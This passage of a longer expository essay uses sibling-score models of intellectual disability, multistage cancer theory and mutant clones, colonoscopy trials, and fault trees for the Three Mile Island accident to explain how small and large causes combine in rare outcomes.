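Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sibling similarity can reveal key insights into genetic architecture*, worked out exactly what siblings' scores should look like. Let *z* be one person's score in standard deviations from the average, and let *h*² be the heritability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from genetic differences. If many small inherited effects add up, parents pair at random and siblings' environments are independent, the scores of that person's siblings follow a bell curve with

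average = ½*h*²*z* and variance = 1 − *h*⁴/4

The ½ comes from how parents pass on genes. A person usually has an extreme score partly because of the parents' genes and partly because the random shuffle of those genes at conception moved the score further in the same direction. A sibling has the same parents but gets a new shuffle. For a completely heritable trait, siblings therefore average halfway between the population average and the extreme person. With a heritability of 50%, they average a quarter of the way from the population average towards the extreme person.

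When the cause is a new mutation with a large effect, siblings don't share it, so their scores match the population's. An inherited variant with a large effect produces two groups of siblings. About half have the variant and an extreme score, and the other half look like everyone else. The average across both groups is about halfway between the extreme score and the population average, as it is when there are many small causes, so telling the two cases apart requires looking at the spread of the scores.

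### A million pairs of siblings

The physician and geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1938 that most intellectual disability is the low end of normal variation, but that severe disability is not. He had begun work at an institution in Colchester for Britain's Medical Research Council ten years earlier, according to *Reception of Lionel Penrose's Study on "Mental Deficiency" in 1930s Britain*. According to a review of the resulting report, *A Clinical and Genetic Study of 1,280 Cases of Mental Defect*, the staff visited each family two or three times on average and assessed every relative they could find.

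It took almost eighty years for anyone to test both halves of the hypothesis on a large scale. Reichenberg, Cederlöf and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity in the genetic and environmental causes of the intellectual disability spectrum*, used the intelligence tests that Sweden and Israel gave before military service to nearly all young men, and in Israel also to many young women. The data included 400,426 pairs of brothers in Sweden and 610,391 pairs of siblings in Israel. Both armies scored the tests from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 2. Reichenberg and colleagues counted a score of 1, the lowest 3%, as mild disability and used medical diagnoses to identify severe disability.

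| Average score | Sweden | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| All brothers | 5.10 | 5.49 |
| Brothers of people in the lowest 3% | 3.31 | 3.36 |
| Brothers of people with severe disability | 5.17 | 4.90 |

In Sweden, people in the lowest 3% scored 4.10 points below average, and their brothers scored 1.79 points below average, about 44% as far below. In Israel, the figure was 47%. The brothers of severely disabled Swedes did not score below average.

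In the Swedish data, the brothers of people with severe disability had an average IQ of about 100, far higher than the threshold model predicts. Someone with an IQ of 30 is 70 points below the average. If their brothers shared 44% of that gap, as brothers do for mild disability, they would average about 69, and more than half of them would fall below the usual cut-off for a diagnosis.

For mild disability, both the average and the spread of the brothers' scores fit many small causes. The Swedish brothers' scores had a standard deviation of 1.80, slightly below the population's 1.95, as the model of many small causes predicts. If half the brothers had scored 1 and the other half had scored like the general population, the standard deviation would have been about 2.5. The Israeli data fit this model less well, because the brothers' scores had a standard deviation of 2.46, against 1.94 for the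 population. Some Israeli families may have had larger inherited causes.

Brothers share a home as well as genes, so Reichenberg and colleagues also compared twins. Among Swedes in the lowest 3%, the identical twins of 79 people averaged 1.96 and the fraternal twins of 123 people averaged 2.78. From the difference, they estimated that genes explain 46% of the gap between this group and the population, and that shared environment explains another 30%. The estimates for variation across the whole range of scores were similar, at 55% and 28%. Genes and shared environment together could therefore put brothers near the halfway point without mild disability being completely heritable. Half of the genetic 46%, plus the 30% for shared environment, is 53%, a little more than the 44% and 47% for ordinary brothers.

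Family resemblance can support Penrose's hypothesis more strongly for severe disability than for mild disability. If severely disabled people resemble their siblings much less than other people resemble theirs, severe disability must have different causes from variation in the normal range. But similar family resemblance in mild disability and in the normal range doesn't prove that the causes are the same, because two different sets of genes could run in families equally strongly. Reichenberg and colleagues acknowledge this. They also had too few twins with severe disability to study them separately.

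The comparison for severe disability uses only pairs in which one brother had it and the other did not, so it leaves out families in which an inherited condition severely affected both. Also, the Israeli brothers without severe disability averaged 0.59 points below the population, or about 4 to 5 IQ points, although Reichenberg and colleagues describe their scores as "indistinguishable" from the population's. With 297 pairs, that difference is about five standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. It is still only about a quarter of the shift for mild disability, so most severe cases in Israel, though perhaps not all, probably also had separate causes.

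Some of those separate causes are now known. Jessica Wright (2013), writing for The Transmitter, reported two sequencing studies that found new mutations in about half of severely disabled people who had no large genetic disruption. Large causes may also be non-genetic. Reichenberg and colleagues list lack of oxygen at birth, rubella during pregnancy and lead poisoning as possible causes. In their own data, complications around the time of birth were more strongly associated with severe disability than with mild.

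### More severe cases than one bell curve allows

A simpler test, which doesn't need data on siblings, is to compare the number of severe cases with the number a bell curve predicts. On a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 7 people in a million have an IQ below 35, which is 4.33 standard deviations below average. The best figures for comparison come from a Swedish study led by Paul Lichtenstein, which Plomin (2022) reviews in *The origins of intellectual disability*. Out of more than four million people, 37,787 (0.9%) had a diagnosis of intellectual disability. A tenth of those diagnoses were severe or profound, which is about 900 per million people, or over 120 times as many as the bell curve predicts.

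Measurement error can't easily explain a difference that large. Even if clinicians had given these diagnoses to everyone with an IQ below 50, the bell curve would predict only about 430 diagnoses per million people. The standard deviation would have to be nearly 21 instead of 15 for 900 people per million to fall below 35.

The ratio of milder to severe cases is just as far off. On a bell curve, about 3,100 people score between 35 and 70 for each person below 35. Swedish clinicians diagnosed nine milder cases for each severe one. They certainly missed some people with mild disability, since 2.3% of the population should score below 70 and only 0.9% had a diagnosis, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

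Someone who had studied only mild disability could therefore have measured its frequency perfectly, fitted the right curve, and still underestimated the frequency of severe disability a hundredfold. The factory with the exploding boiler had the same problem, but there was a clear gap between its two kinds of accident. Here the two groups overlap, so a chart of IQ scores has no obvious break to show that severe disability has separate causes.

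The upper end of the scale has no comparable group. According to *Genetics and intelligence differences*, a study of 370,000 pairs of Swedish siblings found that scores in the top 4% ran in families just as strongly as scores in the rest of the range. The middle of the curve is therefore a fairly good guide to the upper end but a poor guide to the lower end.

### Risk within families

The Lichtenstein study also measured the risk to relatives, using diagnoses instead of test scores. Plomin reports that full siblings of people with intellectual disability were 8.4 times as likely to have a diagnosis as siblings of unaffected people. The ratio was 3.5 for second-degree relatives, such as nieces and half-siblings, and 2.0 for first cousins. The threshold model predicts this kind of steady decline, and the figure for siblings is close to the ninefold risk in the invented example above. Because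 the condition affects only 0.9% of people, more than nine in ten siblings of those affected still do not have it.

The twin results are harder to explain. When one identical twin had a diagnosis, the other also had one in 73% of cases, compared with 9% for fraternal twins. Fitting the threshold model to all the relatives together gave a heritability of 95%, which Plomin calls "astonishing". This is the heritability of the underlying liability, not of the diagnosis, and the estimate depends heavily on 116 pairs of identical twins. Reichenberg and colleagues, also using Swedish twins, estimated a heritability of 46% for mild disability.

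Plomin considers interactions between genes as an explanation for the high figure for identical twins, but finds that they would not fit the smooth decline across other relatives. New mutations may partly explain the high figure. A mutation that arises in an egg or sperm is shared by identical twins but not by fraternal twins or other siblings, so a twin study would count it as genetic even though neither parent has it. If new mutations do contribute, the 95% figure combines inherited liability with single large causes that do not run in families.

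The study also found that half-siblings who shared a mother had 4.6 times the usual risk, compared with 2.9 times for those who shared a father, and that 59% of the people with a diagnosis were male. Plomin suggests that damaged genes on the X chromosome, of which males have only one copy, might explain both findings. These would be large causes that run in families, so the cases don't divide neatly into small inherited causes and large new ones.

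### How small and large causes combine

Two studies of patients in northern Finland show that people with mild intellectual disability have more damaging mutations than other people, which would not be so if mild and severe disability had entirely separate causes. The first, *Contribution of rare and common variants to intellectual disability* (Kurki, Saarentaus and colleagues, 2019), covered 442 patients. It found a rare damaging variant in a gene already linked to intellectual disability in 27% of those with more severe disability and 13% of those with mild disability. Common variants, which each have tiny effects, also mattered in both groups. A *polygenic score*, which adds up the effects of many of these variants, explained 2.2% of the variation in risk for mild disability and 0.6% for more severe disability.

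Urpa, Kurki and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence for the additivity of rare and common variant burden*, extended the study to 1,096 patients, half of them with mild disability. They found a probable single-gene cause in 32% of patients with moderate to profound disability and 24% of those with mild or unspecified disability. They detected no difference between the two groups' polygenic scores, but the sample may have been too small to show one.

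Urpa and colleagues then tested whether a rare variant matters more in people whose common variants already put them at risk. It did not. The two contributions simply added up, and a model with both explained who had a disability better than a model with either alone. (Their statistical model adds effects on a logarithmic scale of odds, so each contribution multiplies the odds of a diagnosis. Whether causes add or multiply can depend on the scale that someone chooses.)

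The Finnish study recruited only people whose disability had no known cause, so its figures don't measure how common each kind of cause is in the population. It left out patients already diagnosed with a recognisable genetic syndrome, which would make the severe group look less distinct than it is. Reichenberg and colleagues had nearly complete national records but no genetic data, while Urpa and colleagues had genetic data on a selected group. Together the studies suggest that large single causes are much more common in severe disability, but that many people in both groups have a mixture of causes.

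The threshold model can handle this mixture by treating a damaging variant as one large addition to liability. In the table below, the condition again affects 1% of people without the variant, and the combined effect of all other causes follows a bell curve. The last column shows the average contribution of those other causes among people who have the condition.

| Liability added by the variant | Chance of having the condition | Average from all other causes among those affected |
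|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2.7 |
| 1 standard deviation | 9% | 1.8 |
| 2 standard deviations | 37% | 1.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 75% | 0.4 |
| 4 standard deviations | 95% | 0.1 |

A variant that adds four standard deviations is a dominant cause, since it produces the condition in nearly everyone who carries it. A variant that adds two produces the condition only with some contribution from other causes. There is no sharp boundary between them, so calling a cause dominant is a judgement about the size of its effect.

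The table also implies that people with a large single cause should have less risk from other causes. Huang, Wigdor and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the role of common variants in rare neurodevelopmental conditions*, found this pattern in 11,573 British patients, most of whom had intellectual disability or delayed development. Common variants explained about 10% of the variation in risk. Patients with a known single-gene cause had less polygenic risk than the others, by 0.12 standard deviations on a score for educational attainment. The difference is small partly because such scores capture only a fraction of the relevant variants. An earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers found no significant difference.

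This negative relationship arises because a study of patients includes only people who crossed the threshold, and those with a large cause needed less contribution from small ones. It does not mean that one kind of cause protects against the other. In the whole population, the two are not fully independent and may even be positively correlated. Huang and colleagues found evidence that people with more common-variant risk also tend to have more rare-variant risk, as one would expect if people often have children with partners of similar education or ability.

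Large causes also have something like near misses, in which a person carries a damaging variant but has no evident disability. About 4.7% of the Finnish comparison group, which excluded people with known learning disorders, carried rare variants of the same apparently damaging kind in the same genes. Seemingly unaffected parents can also have the same damaging variant as an affected child. One reason may be that these parents had difficulties when they were younger that are no longer noticeable. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, analysed the IQs of 6,495 British children aged 4 to 16. The association between damaging rare variants and IQ weakened as the children grew up, especially among those with the lowest scores. However, only about 1,000 children took the test at age 4, so the researchers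 had to estimate most of the scores for that age from other information.

### Are polygenic conditions really collections of rare ones?

Some geneticists reject the threshold model. They argue that a common "polygenic" disorder is often just a label for hundreds of rare conditions with similar symptoms, each caused by one mutation or a few. Blindness, for comparison, has many unrelated genetic causes, and the average risk to a blind person's siblings is little help in understanding any one of them. On this view, nobody has a disorder because of a thousand tiny effects, and the bell curve of liability is an assumption researchers built into their calculations.

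Family risks can't distinguish many small causes from single large ones. Suppose that a condition affects 1% of people, that a dominant variant inherited from one parent causes one case in six, and that new mutations cause the rest. An affected person's siblings then have a 50% risk if the variant was inherited and a 1% risk if the mutation was new, for an average of about 9%. The earlier example, which had no large causes, gave the same figure. Curnow and Smith warned in 1975 that single-gene and many-gene models are hard to tell apart.

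The best reply comes from genome-wide association studies, which compare hundreds of thousands of common variants between people with and without a condition. If many small effects contribute, larger studies should keep finding more of them. Visscher and Wray report that this happened for schizophrenia. A study with about 3,000 patients found one associated location in the genome in 2009, and by 2014 larger studies had found more than 100. Searches within families, by contrast, had rarely found mutations with large effects. Critics respond that a common variant may only be a marker for a rare damaging mutation nearby. This is possible for some results, but it would have to be true of very many to explain the findings.

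*Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (2026) cites a study of 5.4 million people that found 12,111 associations between common variants and height. Together, these variants explain about 40% of the variation in height. Height is about 80% heritable, so about half of the genetic contribution is still unexplained, and rare variants may account for a substantial part of it.

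Each side seems to be right about part of the range of intellectual disability. The critics' account fits most severe cases. It fits mild disability less well, because the Swedish brothers did not divide into an affected and an unaffected group. The rare variants in the Finnish patients suggest that it fits some mild cases too.

New evidence suggests that this pattern is common. *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits* (Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 traits, including blood measurements, body size and cognitive performance, in up to 369,132 British people. If the same small causes operated across a trait's whole range, people with more extreme traits would have proportionally more extreme polygenic scores. For 68 of the 74 traits, this did not hold in at least one tail. In most of these tails the scores were closer to average than expected, as if something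 other than common variants had put people there. The discrepancy increased further out, from an average of about 0.01 standard deviations for the most extreme 10% of people to 0.33 for the most extreme 0.1%.

Adding known rare variants to the scores reduced the discrepancy in 56 of the 66 tails where the researchers could try it, although the reduction was clear in only 11. A test based on siblings gave broadly similar results. Environmental causes and measurement errors probably contribute as well, as Souaiaia and colleagues acknowledge.

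They think that natural selection is the main explanation. If people with extreme traits have fewer children, variants with large effects stay rare, so they add little to the variation in the population but are concentrated among its most extreme members. In simulations without selection, about 1% of people in the tails had a rare variant with a large enough effect to explain their position. With strong selection against extremes, about 28% did.

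This can make polygenic scores less accurate at predicting extreme traits. For one of the 74 traits, variation in red blood cell size, Souaiaia and colleagues extrapolated from the whole population and expected people with the highest 5% of polygenic scores to have 4.1 times the usual odds of being in the top 1%. The actual figure was 1.8, although the score had predicted well who would be in the top quarter. Souaiaia and colleagues recommend giving sequencing priority to people whose extreme trait the score does not explain, to look for large causes. Urpa and colleagues recommend sequencing for mild intellectual disability as well, since a substantial minority of their mild cases had a probable single-gene cause.

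## Cancer: several mutations in one line of cells

A cancer usually begins after several genetic changes have built up in one line of cells, meaning a cell and its descendants. Nobody can watch this happen inside a person, but the ages at which people fall ill suggest how many changes were needed. For cancer, age at onset therefore replaces the size of the disaster, and the curve to explain is the rate of new cases at each age.

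### Estimating the number of steps from the age curve

In the early 1950s, researchers noticed that adults' death rates from cancer rose with roughly the sixth power of age. *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (Armitage and Doll, 1954) worked out what this would mean if a cell needed several changes to become cancerous.

Suppose that a cancer needs *n* changes in one line of cells, and that each has a small, constant probability per year, written *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. By age *t*, the chance that the first change has happened is about *p*₁*t*, and the same goes for the others. The chance that the first *n* − 1 have all happened is therefore about *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ₋₁ × *t*ⁿ⁻¹. If they must happen in one particular order, only one of (*n* − 1)! equally likely orders counts. The last change must then happen in the year of onset, with probability *p*ₙ. For a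 person with *N* lines of cells,

new cases per person per year ≈ *N* × *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ × *t*ⁿ⁻¹ / (*n* − 1)!

Everything except *t* is constant, so incidence rises as age to the power *n* − 1. A sixth-power rise suggests seven changes, and doubling a person's age multiplies the incidence by 2⁶, or 64.

Armitage and Doll tested this on deaths in England and Wales in 1950 and 1951 among people aged 25 to 74. For cancers of the oesophagus, stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas, the fitted powers of age ranged from 4.97 to 6.48, which suggests six or seven changes. Death rates from cancers of the lung, bladder, prostate, breast, ovary and womb did not follow a single power of age. Armitage and Doll attributed this to smoking, hazards at work and hormones, which can speed up or slow down one of the changes during a person's life. Their explanation is plausible, but a theory that allows such adjustments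 can fit almost any curve.

A rival explanation was that a tumour could grow only from a colony of six or seven cancerous cells. It predicted the same rise with age, but it implied that doubling the dose of a carcinogen would multiply the number of tumours by 32 or 64. In experiments, the number of tumours generally increased in proportion to the dose. The multi-stage theory predicts this if the carcinogen affects only one step.

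The theory also predicts when an exposure matters most. An exposure that causes the first change does most of its damage early in life, because the later changes need time to follow, while one that causes the last change raises the risk at once, but only while it lasts. Yasui and Liu (2025), in *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis*, note that lung cancer incidence rises with about the fourth power of the time a person has smoked, then stays roughly constant after the person quits. This is some evidence that smoking doesn't cause the last change, because if it did, incidence should fall as soon as people quit.

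Armitage and Doll did not think they had proved there were seven stages. Fewer stages would be enough if the rate of one of them increased with age. They also pointed out that strokes, coronary thrombosis and stomach ulcers become more common with age in a similar way, and doubted that all these diseases had the same mechanism.

### One remaining step against two

A stronger test can be done with retinoblastoma, an eye cancer of young children, by comparing patients who needed different numbers of changes to get it. Knudson (1989), in *The ninth Gordon Hamilton-Fairley memorial lecture. Hereditary cancers*, estimated that it occurs in about 5 in 100,000 births and that 40% of patients had a relevant mutation in every cell from conception. Almost all children with tumours in both eyes belong to this group, while most children with a tumour in one eye do not.

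The inherited mutation is a single large cause, like some causes of intellectual disability, but it can't cause a tumour by itself. Millions of cells in the retina carry it, yet affected children have only a few tumours, and some carriers have none. In 1971, the geneticist Alfred Knudson proposed that a tumour needs two events. Children with the inherited mutation already have the first event in every cell, so a tumour needs only one more, while in other children both must occur.

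The age curves of the two groups should therefore have different shapes. If one event remains and its probability is constant, the share of eventual patients who are still undiagnosed falls by the same proportion each month, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If two events remain, hardly any cells have the first one at the start, so diagnoses are rare in the early months and the line is nearly flat before it bends downwards. Among 48 patients, Knudson found a straight line for those with tumours in both eyes and a curved one for those with tumours in one eye.

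The number of tumours fitted too. Carriers had an average of three, distributed as if each cell had the same tiny, independent chance of a second event. Under that distribution, about 5% of carriers should have no tumours, and a few do escape the disease.

About 95% of children who inherit the mutation develop a tumour, compared with about 3 in 100,000 other children, so having one of the two conditions already in place multiplies the risk by roughly 30,000.

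Biologists later confirmed the idea directly when they identified the gene, now called *RB1*, and found that tumours had lost both working copies of it. *The RB1 Story* describes a rare exception, a form of the disease in which both copies of *RB1* are normal and a single event, the massive duplication of a gene called *MYCN*, drives the tumour. The same cancer can therefore come from a conjunction of causes in most children and from one dominant cause in a few.

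Knudson's curves each started at 100% of the patients in a group, so they showed when children fell ill but not how many did. Toki, Yonekura and colleagues (2025) calculated the absolute numbers in *Theoretical Study of Retinoblastoma in the Hereditary and Non-hereditary Processes* and found that the two-hit model predicts only about a tenth of the observed non-inherited cases. A higher mutation rate would match the total number of cases but not the ages at which children fell ill. They suggest that in these children the second mutation usually happens after the retina has stopped growing, by a different and faster process. Their explanation still requires two mutations but no longer assumes that both happen at the same rate.

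### Why the slope does not fix the number of steps

The formula for incidence assumes that partly changed cells multiply no faster than other cells. If the first change makes cells multiply faster, there are soon many more cells in which the second could happen. The changes are then no longer independent, because one raises the chance that the next will occur somewhere in the same line of cells.

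Armitage and Doll (1957), in *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis*, showed that two changes are enough to explain the data if each cell with the first change produces a growing *clone*, a group of cells descended from one cell. After *t* years the clone has *e*ᵏᵗ cells, and each can undergo the second change. The best fit to cancers of the stomach, intestines, rectum and pancreas had an average *k* of 0.13 per year, so clones double about every five years.

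The table compares this model, using that average and one of the fitted rates for the second change, with the original seven-step theory. Both columns show incidence relative to age 35.

| Age | Seven steps at constant rates | Two steps with growing clones |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 60 | 25 | 23 |
| 70 | 64 | 63 |

Real death rates could hardly distinguish between these columns, because diagnoses and exposures change over time. Knudson preferred a two-step model of this kind, partly because seven steps would require very high mutation rates. The two-step model counts only the events that limit how fast cancers appear, so a tumour may contain other mutations that helped it grow.

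The number of steps could also be higher than seven. Yasui and Liu fitted the incidence of eight types of cancer, plus breast cancer in women, with a model in which people differ in susceptibility. Each person's risk rises and then levels off, and the most susceptible people reach this plateau first. The rate in the whole population can keep rising because more people reach their plateau. For pancreatic cancer in women, versions of the model with 7, 10 and 13 steps fitted about equally well.

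There is some direct evidence for the plateau. Yasui and Liu examined US records of 140,566 cancers in one kidney, after which 2,316 patients developed a cancer in the other. The rate of second cancers stayed constant for decades, whatever the patient's age at the first diagnosis. One remaining step would produce a constant rate, as in children with inherited retinoblastoma, but the rate doesn't show how many steps came before.

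Estimating the number of steps therefore requires something besides age. *Only three driver gene mutations are required* (2015) compared groups of patients who had the same type of cancer but different mutation rates. If mutations happen *r* times as fast in one group and a cancer needs *n* of them, that group should have *r*ⁿ times as many cases. For example, if smokers' lung cells mutated three times as fast as other people's and smokers had 27 times as many lung cancers, the cancer would need three mutations, because 3³ is 27.

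The study concluded that three *driver mutations*, which help make a cell cancerous, are enough for the most common type of colon cancer and a common type of lung cancer. This method is better than using the slope alone because clone growth affects both groups and so partly cancels out. But if smoking also makes clones grow faster, some of the extra cancers come from that faster growth, and the method overestimates the number of mutations needed.

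The number of mutations needed may vary even within one type of cancer. *Geographic and age variations in mutational processes in colorectal cancer* found about 1.2 times as many driver mutations in colorectal tumours that appeared late in life as in those that appeared early. Some of the extra mutations may have been unnecessary, or different combinations may be enough to cause cancer in different people.

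### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

If a cancer needs several changes, healthy tissue should contain many cells with some of them. Suppose three changes are necessary, in any order, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given line of cells by age 70. By the usual near-miss ratio, for every line with all three changes, there should be about 3,000 with exactly two and about 3 million with exactly one. Most of these cells do no harm, so they are near misses, not intermediate events.

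For a long time researchers could see very little of this, because ordinary sequencing misses mutations that only a few cells share. *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* (Martincorena, 2019) reports that studies in the 1990s stained sun-exposed skin and found clones of a few hundred cells with mutations in *TP53*, an important cancer gene. In 2015, Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues sequenced 234 small samples of normal eyelid skin from four people and found driver mutations in roughly 18 to 32% of the cells.

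A later study of donated bodies, *A clinically annotated post-mortem approach to study multi-organ somatic mutational clonality*, found mutations in the gene *NOTCH1* in about 15% of healthy skin cells and in *TP53* in about 5%, close to earlier estimates. Most skin clones are less than a millimetre across, but some are larger. *Spatial constraints govern competition of mutant clones in human epidermis* examined 16 square millimetres of cancer-free skin from each of ten patients having skin cancers removed. Every patient had at least one clone covering more than a tenth of the sample. These patients were unusually prone to skin cancer, so their clones may be larger than most people's.

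The oesophagus gets no sunlight, and its cells have only about a tenth as many mutations as skin cells, but its mutant clones are more extensive. A 2018 study of it by Martincorena and colleagues covered 844 samples from nine donors aged 20 to 75, according to *Mutations in normal tissues*. *Commonalities and differences in the mutational signature and somatic driver mutation landscape* reports that cells had several hundred mutations each in donors in their twenties and more than 2,000 by their sixties. Most of these mutations did nothing, but clones with mutations in 14 cancer genes had spread more than expected by chance.

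*Aging-associated mechanisms and metabolic vulnerabilities in esophageal carcinoma* reports tens to hundreds of such clones per square centimetre. In middle-aged and older donors, 12 to 80% of the tissue had *NOTCH1* mutations and 2 to 37% had *TP53* mutations. *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma* reports that such clones cover under 10% of the tissue in people in their twenties and as much as 80% in people over 60.

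Studies of nine and four donors are too small to show how much people differ. In *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025) studied cheek swabs from 1,042 volunteers. Their sequencing method made fewer than five errors per billion letters of DNA, so they could trust a mutation that appeared in only one molecule. They found about 62,000 driver mutations, or 60 per person, although they read each gene only about 665 times in each sample. Among older volunteers, 10 to 20% of cheek cells had a driver mutation. About 90% of the mutations were in fewer than one in a thousand copies of the gene, so most of the clones were tiny.

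The prediction that partly changed cells would be common was therefore right. The same pattern appears at a later stage in the pancreas. Yasui and Liu cite a study that found an average of 13 precancerous growths per cubic centimetre of pancreas, which implies hundreds in an adult. Yet fewer than 2% of people ever get pancreatic cancer.

### Clones that hinder tumours

Mutant cells could also greatly outnumber tumours because many of the mutations have little to do with cancer. Comparing tumours with the healthy tissue they came from helps to distinguish these explanations, since a mutation that is a step towards cancer should be much more common in the tumours.

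| Gene | Share of cheek cells with a driver mutation, ages 65 to 85 | Share of head and neck tumours with a mutation |
|---|---|---|
| *TP53* | 3% | 69% |
| *NOTCH1* | 10% | 16% |

These figures from Lawson and colleagues imply that a cell with a *TP53* mutation is about 70 times as likely to start a tumour as a cell without one, whereas a *NOTCH1* mutation makes a tumour only about 1.7 times as likely. The calculation assumes that the mutations came before the tumours and that the volunteers were similar to the cancer patients, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the contrast between the two genes is too large to dismiss. Lawson and colleagues conclude that *NOTCH1* clones are probably no more likely than normal cells to become cancerous.

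In the oesophagus, *NOTCH1* mutations are more common in healthy tissue than in cancers. This may be because they help cells spread through normal tissue but hinder tumours. Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023), in *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, found both effects in mice. Cells without the gene displaced their neighbours, but tumours without it grew more slowly. Clones with these mutations may also take up space that more dangerous ones would otherwise occupy.

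So a state that looks like partial progress towards a disaster can make the disaster less likely. Someone who counted every mutant clone in an oesophagus as a near miss would overestimate the danger, and removing all the *NOTCH1* clones might cause more cancers.

The order of the changes also matters. Mutations in *CDKN2A*, *PTEN* and *SMAD4* are common in head and neck cancers but seem to give cells in the healthy mouth little or no advantage. Lawson and colleagues suggest that these mutations help a cell only later in a tumour's development. If so, their effects depend on which other changes are already present, and treating each mutation as a separate step with a fixed rate is only an approximation.

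### Removing polyps

Doctors can't remove the microscopic clones in most organs, but the bowel has intermediate stages that are large enough to see. Many colorectal cancers develop from polyps, small growths on the lining of the bowel. The first mutation is often in the gene *APC* and produces a small, slow-growing polyp. Later mutations, such as one in *KRAS*, let it grow further. Most polyps never become cancerous. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the whole large bowel with a flexible camera and can remove any polyps found, along with the cells that have accumulated these mutations.

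Screening can also find existing cancers, which may save lives but doesn't prevent the disease. A lasting fall in new cancers is therefore better evidence than a fall in deaths alone that removing polyps prevents cancer.

A British trial led by Wendy Atkin found such a fall. It offered some of its roughly 170,000 participants, aged 55 to 64, a single examination with a shorter camera that reaches only the lower bowel. About 71% of those invited accepted. After 17 years, the invited group had 26% fewer colorectal cancers than the control group and 30% fewer deaths from them. Nearly all of the reduction in cancers was in the lower bowel, where doctors could remove polyps, so a general difference in health between the groups is unlikely to explain it.

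The results for a full colonoscopy were less impressive at first. In the NordICC trial, reported in 2022, Michael Bretthauer and colleagues followed about 85,000 people in Poland, Norway and Sweden, some of whom were invited to have a colonoscopy. After ten years, 0.98% of the invited group and 1.20% of the others had developed colorectal cancer, a reduction of 18%, or one cancer prevented for every 455 invitations. The disease had killed 0.28% of the invited group and 0.31% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

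Only 42% of the people invited in NordICC had the colonoscopy, which diluted its measured effect. The researchers estimated that the reduction would have been about 31% if everyone had attended. Ten years may also be too short to judge the effect. A polyp can take a decade or more to become a cancer, and screening raises the early count of cancers by finding those that people already have.

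## Reactor accidents: layers of protection and shared failures

Engineers design a nuclear reactor so that its core can melt only if several layers of protection fail. Analysts try to calculate the probability of a core melt from the failure rates of the reactor's parts. Near misses are easier to count in reactors than in the human body, because the law requires US plants to report them.

The earliest estimates of accident probability were little better than guesses. In 1957, a US government study called WASH-740 estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude"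 of the probability.

### Event trees and fault trees

*Probabilistic risk assessment* replaces one large guess with many smaller estimates. An *event tree* starts with an initiating fault, such as a pump that stops, and follows it through each safety system that should respond. At each system, the tree splits into one branch for success and one for failure. The frequency of any path is the frequency of the initiating fault multiplied by the probability of each branch on it.

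A *fault tree* supplies the branch probabilities by breaking a system's failure into failures of its components. If the system fails only when several components all fail, the analyst multiplies their failure probabilities. If any one failure is enough, the analyst adds them, which is accurate when the probabilities are small. For example, a cooling system might have two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands and draw water through a shared valve that sticks shut once in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in a million demands, so the valve causes 99% of the system's failures.

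The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, published the first full assessment of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. Four years later, analysts could try the study's methods on a real sequence of events, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water called feedwater. If the feedwater stops, the reactor water heats up, its pressure rises and a relief valve opens. If that valve sticks open, cooling water escapes from the reactor. Emergency pumps should replace the lost water, and the operators can stop the leak by closing a second valve, the block valve.

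The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980), which advises the NRC, had three of its fellows estimate how often this sequence should occur in reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, which made the Three Mile Island reactor.

| Step | Estimate | Frequency of the sequence so far, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Feedwater stops | 3 per reactor-year | 3 |
| Relief valve is free to open | 0.5 | 1.5 |
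| Relief valve sticks open | 0.03 | 0.045 |
| Operators turn off the emergency pumps | 0.027 | 0.0012 |
| Operators don't close the block valve in time | 0.125 | 0.00015 |

The second step is included because a telephone survey found that plants kept the relief valve blocked about half the time. The result is one such accident in about 6,600 reactor-years.

The last two probabilities are correct only if operators make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. The fellows put the chance that one operator would wrongly turn off the pumps at 0.3 and the chance that one would miss the stuck valve at 0.5, then cubed both numbers because three people might be in the control room. But those people read the same instruments and had the same training. The fellows also pointed out that the written procedure called for interrupting the pumps when the water level read high, as it did in this accident,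 so the procedure may have been at fault.

If all three operators would make the same mistake, the two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5, and the accident should happen about once in 150 reactor-years, 44 times as often. The committee reports an even larger difference found by engineers at the French utility Électricité de France, who calculated a probability of about 3 in 10 million with the 1975 methods, but as much as 6 in 1,000 when they connected the events through operator errors.

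The estimated frequency of the accident also depended on the choice of tree. The *Reactor Safety Study* had modelled its pressurised-water reactor on a Westinghouse reactor, and its trees left out the fact that any loss of feedwater would open the relief valve in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. When the fellows traced the accident through two of the original trees, they got frequencies of 0.08 and 0.0008 per reactor-year. They concluded that analysts could have drawn a suitable tree before the accident, since the data and the method already existed.

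The committee also warned that the probability of a past sequence of events is "ill-defined", because it depends on which similar sequences an analyst groups with it. The Tenerife collision presents the same difficulty, because the bomb was necessary for that collision but not for runway collisions in general.

### What shared failures do to spare pumps

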